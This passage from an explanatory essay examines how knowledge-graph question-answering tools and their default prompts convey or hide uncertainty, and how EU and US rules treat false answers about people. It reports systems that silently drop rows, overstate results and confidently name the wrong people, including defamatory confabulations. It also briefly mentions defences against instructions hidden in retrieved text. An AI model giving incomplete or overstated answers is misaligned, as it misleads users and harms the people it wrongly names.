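- Add the date of the data and a note about missing names, unless somebody has certified that the list is complete.

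Li and Song propose that the system also record the evidence behind each answer. They would keep the answer, the support for it and the remaining uncertainty separate in what users see. For the Northgate answer, the record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Graph snapshot | Copy made on 1 March 2026 |
| Linked entities | Northgate Ltd, Northgate Holdings |
| Relation followed | director of |
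| Supporting paths | (Ana Ruiz, director of, Northgate Ltd); (Paul Shaw, director of, Northgate Ltd) |
| Unsupported parts | Dana Cole, Ivo Petrov |

The interface does not need to display all of this. If a user later complained about Cole, the developer could see from the record that the linker had kept both companies. For Shaw, the developer could check whether he had resigned before or after the graph's snapshot date.

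## What deployed systems tell users and what the rules require

A developer who builds on a ready-made library inherits its default answer prompt, the instructions the model receives along with the facts. Unless the developer changes that prompt, it largely determines whether users see any sources or signs of uncertainty.

### Default answer prompts

LangChain's component for Neptune, Amazon's graph database, uses by default the prompt described earlier, which tells the model never to doubt the database rows and not to mention them. The prompt tells the model to admit it doesn't know the answer in only one case, when there are no rows.

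This wording dates from May 2023. According to LangChain's *Update Cypher QA prompt (#5173)*, the model sometimes refused to answer even though the query had found the answer. Cypher queries often return bare names without the facts around them. In the Neptune prompt's example, the question is which managers own Neo4j stocks, and the data consists of two company names labelled "manager", with no mention of stocks. Those names alone don't show that the managers own the stocks. LangChain fixed the problem by declaring the data authoritative. The contributor who wrote the fix had tried many versions with fewer instructions, but none worked.

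The fix also makes the model less likely to flag a bad query. Returning the relation and the company with each name would probably prevent the refusals too, and the model could then detect if it had received Northgate's shareholders instead of its directors.

Microsoft's GraphRAG uses a language model to extract entities and relationships from a collection of documents, then groups closely linked entities into communities. The model writes a report on each community, and the system answers questions from those reports. The prompts in *From Local to Global* (2024), the paper that introduced GraphRAG, instruct the model to cite the numbers of the records behind each point and to admit when it doesn't know. They also instruct it to add "any relevant general knowledge" and to leave out anything without supporting evidence. These last two instructions conflict, because general knowledge has no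 record to cite.

Later versions resolve part of this conflict. Mintlify's *Global search*, a guide to searching a whole collection, lists general knowledge as an option that is off by default and may increase hallucinations. If a developer turns it on, the prompt in a copy of the code on Zeeklog requires the model to mark each statement drawn from general knowledge "[LLM: verify]". Default prompts rarely require such a signal about a particular statement. But local search, which handles questions about specific entities and would normally be used for one about Northgate's directors, has a different prompt. In the same copy, that prompt still invites the model to use general knowledge and doesn't require a tag.

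Neo4j's own package has the shortest default instruction of these tools: "Answer the user question using the provided context." *Reliability and Grounding*, from another graph database company, FalkorDB, describes a stricter prompt that forbids outside knowledge.

| Default prompt | Attitude to the data | Sources in the answer | If the data is insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, Neptune | Never doubt it | Do not mention them | Admit ignorance if there are no rows |
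| Neo4j package | Use it | No instruction | No instruction |
| GraphRAG | Summarise it | Cite record numbers | Admit ignorance |
| FalkorDB | Use nothing else | Available to the developer | Say so briefly |

Restricting a model to the data makes its answers less accurate when the data is wrong. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, gave GPT-4o mini, an older model, documents with factual errors. It answered no questions correctly when told to use only the documents, and 35 per cent correctly when also allowed to use its own knowledge.

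### What a prompt cannot enforce

FalkorDB describes abstention in its toolkit as "prompt-level, not enforced", so the model may ignore the instruction to abstain. The toolkit doesn't give the answer a confidence score or mark it when evidence is insufficient. Its fact filter also keeps a minimum number of facts, three by default, however weak they are. A rule like LangChain's, which applies only when retrieval returns nothing, would therefore rarely take effect.

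FalkorDB recommends that developers who need reliable abstention retrieve the evidence first, check its score, and call the model only if the score is high enough. However, the default retrieval method returns no scores. The optional scoring step rates a whole block of text at once, so irrelevant passages lower the score of a block that contains a relevant one, and a threshold chosen for single passages would make the system abstain too often. Earlier releases ranked the least similar results first, so anyone who set a threshold for those releases has to invert it.

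GraphRAG also produces a number that a developer could mistake for confidence. In global search, the model rates each point from 0 to 100 for its importance in answering the question. The false claim "Dana Cole is a director of Northgate Ltd" could get a high rating because it would be very important to the user's question.

### Answers that hide what the program knows

LangChain's component for Neo4j can shorten a list without telling the user. By default, it passes only the first ten rows of a query result to the model. LangChain's *Neo4j integration* shows an example with the limit set to two. The graph lists four actors for the film *Top Gun*, but the system answers, "Tom Cruise, Val Kilmer played in Top Gun."

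If a company had 14 directors, the default setting, which keeps only 10 rows, would omit four of them. The setting that returns database rows unchanged has the same limit. The program has the full result before it discards the extra rows, so it could easily add "showing 10 of 14".

Two other examples on the same page show how rewording can change an answer's meaning. In one, the system is asked how many people played in *Top Gun* and replies that there were four actors. The graph lists four, but the film had more. In the other, the model calls the same four "the main actors", although the graph doesn't rank them and the default instructions for that mode forbid adding information. "The database lists four actors" would be accurate in both cases.

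The component can return the query and the rows with the answer, so an interface could display the evidence, but that option is off by default.

### A consumer product and a professional product

Google Search is the best-known consumer product that answers from a knowledge graph. Its knowledge panels, the boxes of facts beside some search results, often credit Wikipedia for a person's description, but many individual facts appear without a source or date. When Google launched AI Mode, a conversational form of search, in March 2025, it named its Knowledge Graph and web pages among the sources. AI Mode's answers link to web pages and carry a notice that AI responses may include mistakes.

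That notice is a general disclaimer that stays the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The links are specific to the answer, but they show only where a reader could check it, not how likely it is to be correct.

Graphwise sells software for organisations that want to query their own documents and graphs. Under every answer, its GraphRAG app has a references section listing the IDs of the documents it used. The app also turns recognised concepts in the answer into links that open a panel of verified details.

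A professional with access to the documents can check a lot with this information. But a list of documents at the end doesn't by itself show which one supports which name, and a reader may have to open a document to see how old it is. The verified details could also give false reassurance. Dana Cole's panel could give her job and employer correctly even though she is a wrong answer to a question about Northgate Ltd.

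### The person wrongly named

A confident error can harm the user or the person it names. If the system wrongly calls Cole a director of Northgate Ltd, a user might send her a confidential contract, which a warning beside her name might have prevented. Cole sees neither the answer nor the warning. If the user had asked which directors a regulator had banned and the system had wrongly named Cole, she could have lost a job and might never have found out why. Ashley MacIsaac learned of Google's false summary only after he had lost a concert because of it.

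GraphRAG's prompts include a sentence of this kind as an example of good citation. It describes "Person X" as the owner of a company and "subject to many allegations of wrongdoing", followed by record numbers. If the graph had merged two people with the same name, every record could be real and the accusation still false, and the citations would make it more convincing.

The rule for withholding a name can take this harm into account. Suppose that, on the same scale as before, a wrong name costs the person named h points in addition to the c points it costs the user. The system should show the name only if its probability p of being correct satisfies

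p > (c + h) / (1 + c + h)

When c = 1, an accusation with h = 18 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. A warning that fully protected the user would reduce c to zero but lower the threshold only to 18/19, or about 0.947.

This calculation assumes that the warning does nothing for the person named. The warning may help them indirectly, because much of the damage comes from readers who believe the answer and act on it. But that protection depends on every reader taking the warning seriously, which the person named can't control.

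### The EU AI Act

European and American rules deal with these errors in different ways, and only some of them are binding.

| Rule | What it covers | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | High-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, and information for interpreting the output | Not yet applicable |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | AI systems that interact directly with people | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | Applicable since 2 August 2026 |
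| GDPR, Article 5(1)(d) | Personal data | Accurate data, corrected or erased if wrong | Applicable since May 2018 |
| US guidance on clinical decision support | Software that advises health professionals | A basis that the professional can review | Revised in January 2026, not binding |
| NIST's profile for generative AI | Generative AI in any organisation | Testing and monitoring for false output | Published in July 2024, voluntary |

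Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and their providers must state that level in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires providers to give the organisations that use such a system enough information to interpret its output.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on what it is used for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. A general tool that looks up company directors in a knowledge graph would probably not be high-risk, but a system that used the same graph to decide loan applications could be.

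These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. As Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, they now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish technical standards, and providers that follow them will be presumed to comply.

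Users could not tell from an accuracy figure in the instructions whether a particular name was wrong. FalkorDB, for example, publishes average benchmark scores of 76.87 for medical questions and 66.09 for questions about novels. Such figures help buyers compare systems, but a provider could report them honestly and still display every wrong answer unmarked. Neither article expressly requires a confidence score for each answer.

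Article 50(1) covers many more systems but requires much less. Providers must tell people that they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), approved on 20 July, interpret this duty as covering chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents but not rule-based quick answers, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*. A chatbot that gives the wrong names for Northgate's directors is therefore covered, but a fixed database form that returns the same names probably isn't.

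Article 50(2) adds a duty to mark AI-generated text and other media in a form that machines can detect. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Both duties concern where the text came from, not whether it is accurate, so a system could meet them and still wrongly call Cole a director of Northgate Ltd.

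### Accuracy under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people whose data an organisation uses. Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. These duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk. The GDPR covers data about Northgate's directors as individuals, but not facts about the company itself.

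The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has used these provisions against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian data protection authority that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure and that OpenAI had declined to correct it. In March 2025 it complained in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. ChatGPT had falsely described him as convicted of murdering two of his children, alongside correct details such as his home town. noyb argued that a notice about possible mistakes does not excuse false statements about a person.

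European data protection authorities had already taken a similar position in May 2024, when their task force on ChatGPT reported that warning users about unreliable output is helpful but does not satisfy the accuracy principle. The complaint and the task force report do not settle the law, but they suggest that a disclaimer is a weak defence in Europe when the harm falls on someone other than the reader.

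A knowledge graph makes some corrections easy. If Paul Shaw objected that he had resigned, an editor could add an end date to his triple, and a system that filtered by date would stop naming him. Editing the graph wouldn't help Cole, because her triple correctly names Northgate Holdings and the false statement arises only when the extractor answers a question about Northgate Ltd. Ivo Petrov has no triple to correct. For Cole and Petrov, the company would have to change the linker, the extractor or the check on its answers, then test whether the error had gone.

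### American law and guidance

An American court gave a disclaimer more weight in a defamation case against OpenAI. In 2023, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The judge relied partly on ChatGPT's warnings and on the fact that the journalist had not believed the claim, but also on other grounds, including a lack of proof that OpenAI was at fault.

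US guidance on clinical decision support comes closer than the other rules to requiring signals about individual answers. Under federal law, some software that advises health professionals is not a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration's device rules don't apply to it. One condition is that professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients or analyses medical images.

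The agency's guidance on this condition recommends giving professionals the relevant facts about the patient and pointing out missing or unexpected data. If a tool searches a biomedical graph for drugs that treat a disease without causing a certain side effect, an evidence path would help show why it suggested a drug. The tool would also need to say when the graph has no information on the side effect. Kitzelmann's support score omits this, so a doctor who saw only a score of 1 would not know that the information was missing.

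The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, uses the word "confabulation" for confidently stated but false content that may mislead users. NIST warns in its generative AI profile that a model can also make up the reasoning or citations that appear to justify an answer. It also advises organisations to verify the sources and citations in a system's output before and after release. Under NIST's definition, Shaw, Cole and Petrov are all confabulations if the system names them confidently, whether the error came from the graph or the model.

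### Whether systems should show more

One argument for stronger signals is that programs often already have the information. LangChain's component has the query, the rows it returned and the row count. FalkorDB stores which passages produced each relationship in the graph. Showing this to users takes some design work but no new research, and users could then catch errors that a general disclaimer would not reveal.

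Calibrated scores and checks of a live register cost more, so a small company with an internal search tool may reasonably decide that showing record numbers and a date is enough.

Another objection is that uncertainty signals clutter answers. The user experiments partly support this, since several detailed displays failed to improve people's decisions. The objection is stronger against marking every sentence than against putting a short note such as "no record found" beside a single name.

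The most serious objection is that signals can shift responsibility to users. A tag such as "[LLM: verify]" is honest, but it leaves the checking to the reader. Microsoft's guidance for GraphRAG, reposted in CSDN's *What is GraphRAG?*, describes a system for trusted users with expertise in their field, who should analyse the answers and trace where the information came from. It is reasonable to expect this of a professional analyst, but not of a member of the public who asks one question on a phone.

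Toolmakers also leave much of the responsibility to developers. Microsoft describes its public GraphRAG code as a demonstration, not an officially supported product, although the company also offers the technology through its Discovery research platform. Microsoft's *Manual Prompt Tuning* explains how to replace the default prompts. FalkorDB's *Reducing LLM Hallucinations* states that no retrieval technique eliminates hallucinations and leaves developers to define when the system abstains. In FalkorDB's toolkit, however, using a custom prompt switches off two protections against retrieved text disguised as instructions.

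The organisation that runs the service is usually in the best position to prevent harm because it chooses the graph, the prompt and the threshold for showing a name, and can check its defaults before release. The GDPR similarly places the duty of accuracy on whoever decides why and how to use the personal data. Users can do part of the checking, but they can't do it for Cole, who needs a way to report the error herself. Google lets people claim their own knowledge panels and suggest corrections once it has confirmed their identity. A company with a smaller system could publish a contact address and use its stored record of the evidence to find out why the system named Cole.
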